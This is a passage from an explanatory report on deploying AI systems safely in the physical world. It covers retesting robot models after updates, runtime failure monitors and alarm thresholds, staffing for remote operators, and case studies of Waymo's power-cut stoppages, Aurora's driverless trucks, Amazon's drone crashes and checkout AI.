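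If a robot endangers someone, the firm should stop every robot that runs the same model until it knows the cause. A named person on each shift should make that decision, and that person should not be held responsible for late orders. The site also needs enough staff to carry on by hand for a few days, because otherwise a manager will find reasons to keep the robots running.

### Retesting after an update

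A record without failures applies only to the version of the system that was tested. After an update, the old 30,000 picks show what the previous model could do, and the new model may fail on goods that the old one handled well. *Physical AI* points out that changes outside the model also alter the system under test, such as changing how often the robot receives commands or how many past images the model uses. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, describe how an early error changes the inputs to every later stage. New camera software may therefore require new tests of gripping and placing, even if the software for those steps hasn't changed.

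Models' rankings can also change after training. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on one robot arm, π0.5 came last of the five vision-language-action models on open-ended tasks, but first on fixed tasks after training on them. The tasks and starting versions differed between the two comparisons, so training may not explain the whole reversal. Still, a buyer who trains a model on its own products should compare the trained version with the alternatives again.

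After any update, the firm should repeat:

- every hazard case in simulation, and every emergency stop on a real robot
- the settings at which a backup controller takes over, if engineers chose them by testing the old model
- every past failure that the site has recorded, including those that earlier updates fixed
- a random sample of ordinary work, large enough to reveal a decline

The random sample is usually the largest part. According to *Physical AI*, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between a 60 per cent success rate and a 70 per cent one requires about 356 independent trials of each policy. By the same method, telling 98 per cent from 99 takes about 2,300 picks with each version. At 300 picks an hour, that is under eight hours per version, which is little time to spend to avoid doubling the number of failures across a fleet.

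If the update passes, the firm should install it on one robot first and then on a tenth of the fleet, under the same stopping conditions as the original release. The firm should also keep the old version ready and practise reinstalling it before it needs to.

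## Watching robots at work and calling in a person

Even a robot that has passed every test will sometimes fail at work. A runtime monitor is a separate check that watches a system as it acts and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. The alarm is useful only if it comes early enough and a person or a backup controller can respond.

### Four kinds of monitor

A robot that is about to fail often keeps changing its plan. STAC, a method in Agia's dissertation, checks for this by comparing successive action chunks, which are the short sequences of commands a policy plans. If a policy plans 50 commands and the robot executes 25 before planning again, the old and new plans overlap for 25 commands. Two single plans might differ by chance, for example if one goes left around a box and the other goes right, so STAC samples many plans each time and compares the two sets statistically. It adds up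 the differences over the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. STAC tends to miss failures in which successive plans agree, such as when a robot sticks to a plan that puts an item in the wrong tote.

Other monitors use a policy's activations, the intermediate values a neural network computes between its input and output. One method, SAFE, trains a classifier on activations from successful and failed runs. Park, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* that SAFE labels every moment of a failed run as a failure, even if the robot worked normally until the last few seconds.

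Progress probes need data only from successful runs. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear formula that uses the activations to estimate how much of the task remains. If a successful run normally takes 20 seconds, half the task should remain after 10 seconds. If the probe estimates that 80 per cent remains, the robot is 30 percentage points behind schedule, and the monitor raises an alarm if that gap exceeds its threshold. The calculation takes about 0.03 milliseconds, compared with 550 milliseconds for a large video-based model in the same tests.

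A vision-language model, which accepts images and text, can judge a robot's progress without access to its policy. Agia gave one the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and asked whether the robot was failing. OpenAI's GPT-4o classed every successful run of a simulated box-closing task as a failure when it received only a single image, but only 9 per cent of them when it received video. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to reply, so Agia used it for slow failures, such as a robot that stalls, and STAC for sudden ones. Newer models may answer faster.

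Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, try to predict the risk of the next action before the robot takes it. One part of their monitor scores the current camera image for signs of failure. Another part takes the proposed action chunk, predicts a compressed description of the scene after the movement, and scores that in the same way. Either score can trigger the alarm. To check that the predictor was using the proposed movement, the researchers gave it action chunks from other runs of the same task. Its balanced accuracy fell from 76.4 to 66.5 per cent. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs left alone, so guessing scores 50.)

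### How many failures they catch, and when

The table compares three sets of results. Darwish and colleagues measured which objects in the image most influenced the policy's next action and compared the pattern with that of a successful run.

| Monitor | Robot and tasks | Failures detected | False alarms | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwish and colleagues | Four policies in simulation, ten kitchen tasks with reworded instructions | 87–100% | 3–5% of successful runs | Median of 5 to 12 seconds into a 20-second run |
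| Bhardwaj and colleagues | π0.5 in simulation, six handling tasks | 64% | 5% of successful runs | On average, 60% of the way through |
| Agia (STAC with GPT-4o) | A real mobile robot pushing a chair | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 successful runs | 9.6 seconds on average |

The perfect scores rest on very few failures. Darwish and colleagues' 100 per cent is 11 out of 11, and a monitor that misses a quarter of failures could also score Agia's ten out of ten. The failures that Darwish and colleagues' monitor missed are also a problem for warehouses, because in most of them the policy was responding to the right object but the gripper missed it.

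Many alarms came late. Bhardwaj and colleagues' progress probe had detected none of the failures a quarter of the way through a run and only 19 per cent by halfway. A version of SAFE that uses earlier moments in the run had caught 37 per cent by halfway, but it needed 300 failed runs for training. On a real robot arm, the probe separated good moments from bad ones better than SAFE, but it did worse than chance at detecting spilled coffee beans, possibly because the beans took up so little of the image.

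Liu and colleagues tested their monitor on a real robot. Its balanced accuracy was 71 per cent for folding cloth, 90 per cent for stacking plates and 80 per cent for picking up cubes, but this measure does not separate missed failures from false alarms. In simulation, the average first alarm came between 31 and 59 per cent of the way through failed runs, counting a missed failure as 100 per cent. Those timings are averaged over false-alarm targets from 5 to 25 per cent, so they are earlier than they would be at the 5 per cent target the other teams used.

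### Setting the alarm threshold

Somebody has to decide how high a monitor's score may go before the alarm sounds. Conformal calibration sets the threshold using successful runs alone. The firm records n successful runs, takes the highest score from each, and sorts those scores from smallest to largest. For a false-alarm target α, the threshold is the score in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean "round up". With 99 successful runs and a 5 per cent target, this gives 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

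This works because, if a future successful run resembles the 99 others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when all 100 are ordered from lowest to highest. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks between 96 and 100, and the chance of that is 5 in 100.

The 5 per cent false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the firm might have collected. In nine out of ten such sets, the true rate will be between about 2 and 9 per cent. A 5 per cent target needs at least 19 successful runs, and Agia had only ten for the chair test.

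Five per cent is also too high for a busy picking arm, which would raise about 15 false alarms an hour at 300 picks an hour. To cut that to one an hour, the firm would need a target of 1 in 300, which requires at least 299 successful runs. With exactly 299, the threshold would be the highest score, so one odd run could set it. A higher threshold also means that the monitor misses more failures and detects others later. The formula doesn't guarantee how many failures the monitor will catch, and Agia notes that such a guarantee would require failed runs as well.

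The calculation assumes that future successful runs resemble the calibration runs, which statisticians call exchangeability. Distribution shift, such as new packaging, a worn gripper pad or an update to the policy, breaks this assumption. An arm may pick up newly packaged goods successfully but hesitate more, which raises its scores, and the false-alarm rate could climb from 5 to 20 per cent without any increase in failures. A change could also lower the scores of failed runs, which is harder to notice because those failures no longer set off alarms.

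The firm should therefore recalibrate after any such change and check a sample of runs that raised no alarm. It should also use separate runs to build the monitor and to set the threshold. Darwish and colleagues used the same runs for both and say that their 5 per cent is only a nominal target. When they used separate runs, detection for one policy fell from 87 to 76 per cent.

### What happens after an alarm

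The simplest response to a failure is for the robot to try again. This suits a missed grip if the item is undamaged and nobody is close, but the number of attempts needs a limit, perhaps two. If retries resolve 14 of a robot arm's 15 alarms in an hour, a person has to deal with only one.

If a retry fails or would be risky, the robot should enter a safe state before calling for help, because the wait for a reply is unpredictable. A remote operator can then look through the cameras and give advice or take control. Waymo's operators give advice. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the company's cars contact a remote team in unclear situations and that the operator does not take control. Some problems, such as spilled shampoo, need a person on site.

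Many alarms come too late for a person to prevent the failure. Darwish and colleagues' monitor ignores the first two seconds of a run and then waits for three seconds of abnormal behaviour, so it cannot stop a robot in the first five seconds of a run. A bottle dropped from one metre reaches the floor in less than half a second. Even with an immediate alarm, an operator who needs 20 seconds to understand the scene is too late to save a carton sliding off a conveyor. For the same reason, such a monitor can't replace the separate safety controller that stops a robot before it reaches a person.

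There is also little evidence yet that acting on these alarms improves results. Liu and colleagues recorded the alarms on their real robot without letting them change its movements, and Darwish and colleagues worked out from recorded runs when their monitor would have stopped the robot. A buyer should ask for a trial in which the robot responds to its alarms, and for a count of the failures this prevented and the successful runs it interrupted.

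### Supervisors who stop paying attention

When trouble is rare, people are bad at watching robots and stepping in, though a firm might prefer this arrangement. In an experiment published in 1948, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more of the double steps after the first half-hour of a two-hour watch.

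The same weakness contributed to a death in March 2018, when an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the safety operator had been looking at her phone until about one second before the impact. It also criticised Uber's oversight of its operators, including its lack of measures against the complacency that automation encourages.

Watching a robot gets harder as the robot gets more reliable. If a robot needs one three-minute intervention an hour, its supervisor has nothing to do for the other 57 minutes. It is better for the robot to stop itself and call someone, who then has a specific problem to solve and no need to hurry.

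An operator who has approved 50 requests in a row may approve the next one without looking properly. The firm can measure this by occasionally inserting a recorded case that should be refused, much as airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. If operators approve many of these cases, their approval is not a real check, and the firm should reduce the number of requests or shorten the shifts.

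### How many operators a fleet needs

If each robot in a fleet of 200 needs one three-minute intervention an hour, the fleet needs 600 minutes of operator work every hour, enough to occupy ten operators on average.

Ten operators would not be enough, because requests arrive unevenly. Operators who are idle in a quiet minute cannot work on requests that have not arrived yet. The next table uses a standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive at random and that some take longer than others.

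| Operators | Share of requests that wait | Average wait, all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 68% | 2 minutes |
| 12 | 45% | 40 seconds |
| 14 | 17% | 8 seconds |

With exactly ten operators, the queue would tend to keep growing. More would be needed to cover breaks and sickness, or if interventions took longer. Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, says a Waymo delay in San Francisco takes about 20 minutes on average to resolve, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a summary of a Fast Company investigation. If warehouse interventions took that long, the same fleet would occupy 67 operators.

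The formula also assumes that robots run into problems independently of one another. If a network fault stopped all 200 robots at once, 14 operators could help the first 14 immediately, but the last robots would wait about 42 minutes. To start helping every robot within three minutes, the firm would need 100 operators, and almost all of them would be idle on a normal day.

### The San Francisco power cut

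On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the power cut caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests and a backlog, and some replies came so late that waiting cars added to the congestion.

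Waymo's account does not give the number of requests or operators or the length of the waits, so outsiders cannot tell how far its staffing fell short. But *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, from ABC7 News, reports that company data cited by city officials at a later hearing show nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. People had to move more than 60 of the cars by hand. A summary of the hearing by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That figure almost certainly counts stoppages rather than separate cars, since Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, puts the company's Bay Area fleet at just over 800. The same summary says that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including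 the one at the substation.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. It is sensible for one car to ask for confirmation at a dark junction, but the trouble came from hundreds of cars relying on the same people at once.

Waymo says it paused the service as the power cut continued and officials urged residents to stay off the streets. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he had called the company's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the road immediately, Axios reported. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times that day, according to GSMinfo. A warehouse should decide in advance when to stop the whole fleet, so that nobody has to phone and ask for it. For example, it might stop sending out robots if more than 20 signal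 for help within five minutes, and have an engineer look for a common cause.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks during an emergency, so the company needs evidence that the cars choose well without them. Cummings wants federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). A warehouse firm could arrange for operators at another site to help, if the same fault would not affect them.

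Adding operators may not be enough when robots block each other. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, and that remote assistance may struggle to clear such blockages if it treats each car separately. In a blocked warehouse aisle, the operator would need to see all the robots on one map and release the one at the front first.

A robot's safe state can also end if its battery runs out. During holiday gridlock in San Francisco in July 2026, idling Waymo cars drained their batteries and blocked traffic for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). A robot waiting for help should therefore keep enough charge to drive clear of the aisle.

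Waymo has since withdrawn its fleet in advance when it expected a problem that could affect many cars at once. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company paused its service in November 2026 after several of its cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Five days later, it stopped all service in the city from 4 a.m., before the next storms arrived (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). The company loses fares by withdrawing early, but its operators don't have to rescue stranded cars. A warehouse can similarly park its robots away from aisles and fire exits before planned electrical or network work.

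## Sending goods by driverless truck, delivery robot and drone

Someone who works near a warehouse robot can learn what its lights mean and which aisles to avoid, but a pedestrian, a motorist or a child in a park has had no such training and has not agreed to take any risk. The operator can't ask them to stay behind a line, so the vehicle has to be safe around people who do unexpected things.

Conditions also vary far more outdoors than indoors. Two MK30 drones crashed during tests in Oregon in December 2024 because their lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, misread rain as the ground, according to DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025). The drones shut off their propellers more than 200 feet up. A drone should switch off after landing, so a safer design would require a second, independent sign of contact with the ground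 before cutting the power.

### Where a truck, a pavement robot and a drone can stop

The table compares the safe states of three vehicles. Its energy figures are rough estimates for a loaded 36-tonne truck at 65 mph, a 40-kilogram robot at a brisk walking pace, and a drone of just under 80 pounds flying at 200 feet.

| Vehicle | Energy | Usual safe state | When it is dangerous | What must still work |
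|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway truck | 15 million joules | Parked on the hard shoulder or off the road | There is no shoulder, or the truck stops in a traffic lane | Steering, brakes and sensors |
| Pavement robot | 60 joules | Standing still | It stops on a crossing, a kerb ramp or a railway line | Enough power to move out of the way |
| Delivery drone | 20,000 joules | Landed on clear ground | It is above people, traffic or water | Propellers, battery and a view of the ground |

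A driverless truck that stops in its lane after a fault becomes an obstacle to fast traffic, so it has to keep driving until it finds a safer place to stop. At 65 mph, it travels nearly 900 metres in 30 seconds of searching. It therefore needs backup steering, braking and computing that won't fail for the same reason as the main systems.

A pavement robot would hit someone with so little force that where it waits may matter more for safety than how fast it moves. In October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, said that a Starship delivery robot, which was waiting to cross, had blocked the kerb ramp as she crossed a busy road, leaving her in the carriageway when the lights changed. The university paused the trial to investigate. Starship disputed that the robot had kept her off the pavement, but changed its map so that robots would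 wait further from the ramp. The robot's behaviour matched the usual advice that robots should stop when unsure. Its designers needed to mark the places where other people depend on a clear path, and to test the robot there with wheelchair users before the service opened.

A drone has the fewest options when something goes wrong. FLYING reports that Amazon's MK30 drone starts an emergency landing routine if it meets unexpected weather, obstacles or air traffic, and in rare cases when several systems fail. Amazon tests the routine with fog and obstructed landing zones. But the routine needs working propellers, which a drone may not have after hitting a cable.

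### Operating conditions and the safety case

Before a driverless vehicle carries goods in public, its operator should define where and when the vehicle may run, argue that it is safe enough under those conditions, and test that argument. The operator should then extend the conditions only in small steps. Aurora, a US developer of self-driving trucks, has published more about this process than most companies.

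Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines the trucks' operating conditions as public roads in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona with speed limits between 25 and 75 mph, by day and night. The software rejects routes outside these conditions. Trucks run between terminals on the edges of cities, so most of each trip is on the motorway and staff can inspect the truck before and after the trip. Dust storms can still occur on approved routes, so the truck also checks the quality of its sensor signals. It can clean a dirty lens with air and washer fluid, slow down, or pull over and wait.

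The argument is a safety case, which Aurora defines as a logical argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. Nuclear power, aviation and railways used safety cases long before self-driving companies did. Aurora's safety case begins with the claim that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, and divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. In a presentation, Aurora (2024) counted 460 claims in five groups.

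| Group | Main claim | Number of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Proficient | The vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation | 239 |
| Fail-safe | It is acceptably safe when something breaks | 45 |
| Continuously improving | The company evaluates and corrects safety problems that pose an unreasonable risk | 57 |
| Resilient | The vehicle is acceptably safe during foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events | 79 |
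| Trustworthy | The company itself is trustworthy | 40 |

In a simplified example, the claim that a truck is safe when something breaks might rest on two smaller claims: that the truck detects a failed camera, and that it can reach the hard shoulder without that camera. To support the second, engineers could disable cameras on a test track, at night and in heavy traffic, and record whether the truck pulled over safely. If they tested only in daylight, anyone reading the argument could see the gap, which a total of successful miles would not reveal.

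Aurora's general framework contains 460 claims, and the company selects the ones that apply to each use. While a trained operator sits behind the wheel, the safety case includes claims about how Aurora hires and trains operators. When the operator leaves, Aurora replaces these with claims that the truck can handle the same situations alone. Each claim is assigned to a team, which must produce evidence such as test results, a peer review or an audit.

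Aurora said it would not begin driverless operations until it had closed every claim in the safety case for its first route, between Dallas and Houston. At the end of October 2024 it reported that the case was 97 per cent closed. That figure measured how much of the work was complete and was a poor guide to the remaining danger, since one open claim about brakes could matter more than a dozen closed ones about record-keeping.

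Aurora then expanded in steps. Its first release covered daytime trips between Dallas and Houston, and later ones added night driving, the route to El Paso and the climates of the wider Southwest, according to Jacobs in *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route*. Each extension needs new evidence, because daylight tests do not show whether the trucks can detect pedestrians at night.

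### What outsiders can check

Anyone can read Aurora's framework of claims and look for missing hazards. One claim is that Aurora detects faults, but the company keeps most of the evidence private, so outsiders usually can't see how often faults go undetected.

Audits only partly close this gap. Aurora hired the safety firm Edge Case to evaluate its safety case in early 2026. Edge Case compared it with industry standards, and Aurora's safety chief said the results confirmed a strong foundation. FreightWaves' *Aurora unveils safety blueprint ahead of driverless truck debut* reports that the inspection company TÜV SÜD has audited Aurora's safety management system and that an external advisory board provides some oversight. A management audit covers how a company organises its safety work, so it can find that nobody reviews near misses but not whether a truck brakes for a tyre in the road.

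Another difficulty is that Aurora itself decides how much risk is acceptable and judges whether it has met that standard. Its customers and suppliers may disagree. Aurora had closed its safety case before it took people out of the cab in 2025, but the truck maker Paccar asked for an observer to return a couple of weeks later, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026).

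A freight customer can ask Aurora for more safety information than it publishes. Aurora publicly claims that it uses safety performance indicators to monitor safety. The customer could ask for a list of these indicators, the level of each at which Aurora would stop the trucks, and when it last stopped them for that reason. The customer should also ask which evidence Aurora repeated after the latest software update.

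### Driverless freight in late 2026

In the United States, Aurora has the best-documented driverless freight service on public motorways. By July 2026 it covered ten routes across the southern states. Its trucks had driven nearly 440,000 miles without a human driver by the end of June, up from 370,000 in April, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware*. One route runs about 1,000 miles from Fort Worth to Phoenix and takes about 15 hours, whereas federal rules allow a human trucker only 11 hours of driving before a ten-hour rest.

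Most of those 440,000 miles had a person aboard. After Paccar requested it, an observer rode in the cab without driving. Early in 2026, Aurora had 30 self-driving trucks, of which 10 operated without a human driver, and many still carried observers. It did not launch trucks that run with an empty cab until 22 July, when it introduced a second generation based on a vehicle from International. At that point, Paccar and Volvo had not fully approved operation without an observer. A fair comparison between companies needs separate totals for miles without a driver and miles with nobody aboard, because an observer may notice a burning smell or a loose load that the truck's sensors miss.

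Aurora planned to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026, and its manufacturing partner, Roush, expected to be delivering 20 a week by then. The carrier Hirschbach has agreed to buy 500 trucks with Aurora's system, according to Paxton's *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (2026). These plans and orders don't show whether the trucks are safe. In October, Volvo and its partners launched a service in Texas, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026). It presumably still had people aboard, since Volvo's own driverless rollout was due in early 2027. Kodiak, which first ran trucks without drivers on private oilfield roads, was also prioritising motorways.

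Aurora told shareholders early in the year that it had a perfect safety record. That could mean no collisions at all or none that Aurora considers its trucks' fault, and a buyer would need to ask which. Leaving out collisions that weren't the truck's fault is reasonable when another driver runs into a stationary truck, but a truck that brakes oddly may also lead to collisions that nobody blames on it. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has collected and published reports of certain crashes involving automated vehicles, which outsiders can compare with the company's account.

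### Why 440,000 miles cannot show fewer deaths

Crashes involving large trucks killed 5,472 people in the United States in 2023, according to NHTSA. Large trucks drove roughly 330 billion miles that year, so the rate was about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles.

At that rate, human drivers covering 440,000 miles would cause an average of 0.007 deaths. More than 99 such fleets in 100 would have no deaths, so Aurora's record would look the same whether its trucks were safer than average or several times more dangerous. By the 3/p rule for failure-free trials, and treating each death as a separate crash, the number of miles needed without a death is

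3 ÷ (1.7 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 180 million.

Aurora had driven about a quarter of one per cent of that distance. At its pace in the spring of 2026, it would need several centuries to drive the rest. A fleet of 200 trucks, each driving 150,000 miles a year, would take six years, and each software update would weaken the earlier miles as evidence. Aurora issued four major releases within a year of its launch.

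A driverless fleet that caused 20 per cent fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would still probably fail this test, because it would have only about a 9 per cent chance of completing 180 million miles without a death. After a death, the company would need to keep running the trucks and compare the two death rates, which takes far more miles.

Comparing Aurora's trucks with the national average also favours Aurora, because the average includes delivery trucks on city streets and tired drivers on unlit rural roads. Aurora's trucks spend most of their time on motorways, which have fewer deaths per mile. A fair comparison would use human-driven trucks on the same routes at the same hours. Their death rate would be lower than the national average, so Aurora's trucks would have to drive even more miles before the two rates could be compared reliably.

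Less serious crashes are more common and therefore more informative, but 440,000 miles is a short distance even for measuring those. Large trucks in the United States have roughly half a million police-reported crashes a year, or about 1.5 per million miles. At that rate, a fleet of average human drivers would have about an even chance of covering Aurora's distance without a police-reported crash. For now, the argument that Aurora's trucks are safe depends mainly on the evidence in the safety case, though the road record could expose a serious mistake.

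### Two drones and a crane

Two drones hit a crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart on 1 October 2025. The times below come from the NTSB's factual records, reproduced in NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025) and *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds nothing in the way |
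| 07:30–08:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 09:49:03 | The first drone's data stop about 150 feet from the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone leaves the delivery centre |
| 09:58:08 | Amazon loses contact with the second drone near the crane |

The Amazon drones' planned route was about 200 feet above the ground, and the crane reached about 197 feet. Amazon normally scanned for obstacles twice a day, so its information was nearly three hours old. The first drone's battery broke loose and caught fire. The NTSB records list no injuries, although a police sergeant said one person received treatment for smoke inhalation, according to The Washington Times (2025).

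The NTSB records give the facts but no probable cause. Within days, Amazon said it was confident that "there wasn't an issue with the drones or the technology that supports them" and that it would change its procedures to look for moving obstacles, according to AvBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane*. Flights resumed on 3 October, two days after the collisions.

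Amazon's explanation covers why the drones took that route, but not why they hit the crane. The morning was clear and calm, with ten miles of visibility, and the MK30 is supposed to respond to obstacles, yet two drones in succession flew into a large crane. Either their sensors did not detect it in forward flight or the software did not react in time. Both are technology problems, even if a more recent scan would have prevented the accident.

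An obstacle scan needs an expiry time based on how quickly the surroundings can change. If workers can raise a crane in half an hour, a three-hour-old scan is of little use near a building site. Official notices may not include such a crane either. Away from airports, US builders generally have to notify the aviation regulator only about structures more than 200 feet tall, and this crane was slightly shorter.

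The second collision was easier to prevent, because more than seven minutes passed between the loss of the first drone's data and the second drone's departure. When a drone disappears from a route, a simple external limit could block every launch on that route until a person finds out why. A faulty radio would sometimes delay deliveries, but that is a minor problem compared with sending another 80-pound aircraft to the same place.

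External limits can also be set in the wrong place. At a holiday drone show in Orlando in 2024, the organisers set the flight area 59 feet out of position, and the pilot did not update the geofence, the virtual boundary that drones must stay inside. A drone hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery. The pilot had continued the show after losing control of 43 drones, according to the NTSB's final report, as reported in FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026). The company now requires two certified pilots, independent checks of the settings and larger safety zones. A delivery operator could have a second person compare the boundary with the real site before each day's first flight.

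### US federal rules for trucks and drones

No federal agency approves driverless trucks before they go on the road. NHTSA sets equipment standards, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them. NHTSA also encourages developers to publish a voluntary assessment covering 12 aspects of safety, and Aurora's safety report serves as one. The agency can still investigate defects and oversee recalls once vehicles are on the road, as it has with Waymo. States have more say over who may operate driverless vehicles. Texas, where Aurora began, passed a law in 2025 requiring companies to get state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles.

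Other federal trucking rules assume a truck has a driver. If a truck stops on the roadside, the driver must put out warning triangles or similar devices within ten minutes, which a truck with nobody aboard cannot do. Regulators refused to exempt Aurora and Waymo in December 2024, then gave Aurora a temporary waiver in October 2025 to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. The waiver solved the immediate problem, but a fleet that depends on it could lose it.

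Drones face much stricter control before they fly. Amazon's Arizona flights, which went beyond the operator's sight, needed both an air-carrier approval and a specific exemption from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In August 2025 the agency proposed replacing case-by-case exemptions with a general rule, Part 108. *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (Ray, 2026) reports that the rule would set standards for operators and for how drones detect and avoid other aircraft. The final version was due by 7 December 2026, but AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that in the first days of that month it was still under a White House review that had begun on 10 July.

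The most disputed part of the proposal is which aircraft must give way. A drone would generally have the right of way over a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position. The exceptions include busy controlled airspace, aircraft using an airport or heliport, and the most densely populated areas. Some commenters objected that the rules would change from one area to the next, and that pilots would have to yield to drones. A pilot can only give way to a drone after seeing it, and drones are hard to see because they are so small. The right-of-way rules cover only aircraft, so a delivery company would still need its own way of detecting cranes and cables.

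## Installing AI at the checkout

AI at a shop checkout can bill people for goods they didn't take or lead staff to wrongly throw them out as thieves. Shops and restaurants use four main kinds of system, and the errors of each affect different people.

| System | Typical error | Who bears it | How to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop that bills automatically | The bill includes something the shopper put back, or leaves something out | The shopper if the bill is too high, the shop if it is too low | An itemised receipt and a quick refund |
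| Camera that detects unscanned items | It flags someone who scanned everything | The shopper, and the employee who has to deal with it | Scan the item again or check the bag |
| Face recognition | Staff confront the wrong person | The shopper | A second check before anyone approaches, and a way to get off the watchlist |
| Voice ordering | The order has the wrong item or quantity | The customer and the kitchen | Show the order on a screen before payment |

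### Shops that bill automatically

A shopper entering a shop with Just Walk Out, Amazon's checkout-free system, presents a payment method. Cameras and weight sensors then track what the shopper takes from the shelves, according to *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*. Amazon (2024) says the system links the shopper to the payment method through a temporary numeric code, which disappears when the shopper leaves. When a hand touches a product, AI models identify it and add it to a virtual basket under that code. When the shopper leaves, the system charges the card and issues a receipt.

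Cameras and shelf weight sensors make up for each other's weaknesses. A camera may not distinguish two flavours of yoghurt when a hand covers the label, but the weight sensors detect which flavour's shelf got lighter by one pot. They can't identify which of two people standing together took the pot, but the camera often can. Mistakes are most likely when both signals are unclear, for example if two people reach at once and one of them puts a pot back in the wrong place.

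A small error rate matters more on a long receipt. If a system identified each item correctly 99 per cent of the time, a three-item receipt would be right 97 per cent of the time, but a 40-item receipt only 67 per cent of the time. Amazon recommends Just Walk Out for small shops, and says that people doing a big weekly shop prefer to see a running total.

*Amazon is removing its cashierless Just Walk Out system* (Day, 2024) reported that Amazon would take the system out of its existing Fresh grocery shops as it remodelled them. The replacement was the Dash Cart, a trolley with a screen. Blue Book Services' *Amazon walks away from Just Walk Out technology* notes that smart trolleys track items in real time, whereas Just Walk Out sends a receipt later. With the trolley, a shopper can correct a mistake before paying instead of claiming a refund.

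The technology news site The Information, which broke the story, also reported that people in India had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 Just Walk Out sales in 2022. Amazon denied that the system relied on people "watching from afar." It said its employees label real and computer-generated shopping data to improve the models, and do not watch live video to produce receipts.

Both accounts could be partly right, because someone who checks a recording an hour later isn't watching live. Amazon did not say in its reply what share of receipts people checked or corrected, and a buyer needs that figure. Human review is a sensible safeguard for doubtful purchases, but it costs money and may delay the receipt.

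In January 2026 Amazon announced that it was closing all 72 of its Go and Fresh shops, according to Nawrocki's *After Retail Closures, Amazon Pivots on Just Walk Out Technology* (2026). It still sells its checkout-free system, Just Walk Out, to other businesses. Amazon says that more than 360 third-party locations in five countries use the system, up from about 140 in 2024, as do the breakrooms of more than 40 North American fulfilment centres, according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Just Walk Out tech survives as Amazon calls time on Go*. American Banker's *Amazon changes course on its checkout-free tech* reports that customers include sports venues and hospitals, but that large shops and existing buildings remain difficult. The growth suggests that many operators of small outlets find the system worth paying for, but it doesn't show how often the bills are right.

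### Cameras that detect unscanned items

At a self-checkout, a camera above the till can follow each item from the basket to the bag. Software compares these movements with the till's record of barcode scans. If an item reaches the bag without a matching scan, the system can display a message, call an employee or lock the till. It may raise a false alarm when a shopper bags their own water bottle, or when a child grabs something and puts it down again.

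Suppose 100 out of 10,000 baskets contain an unscanned item. The detector catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an unscanned item | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Everything scanned | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

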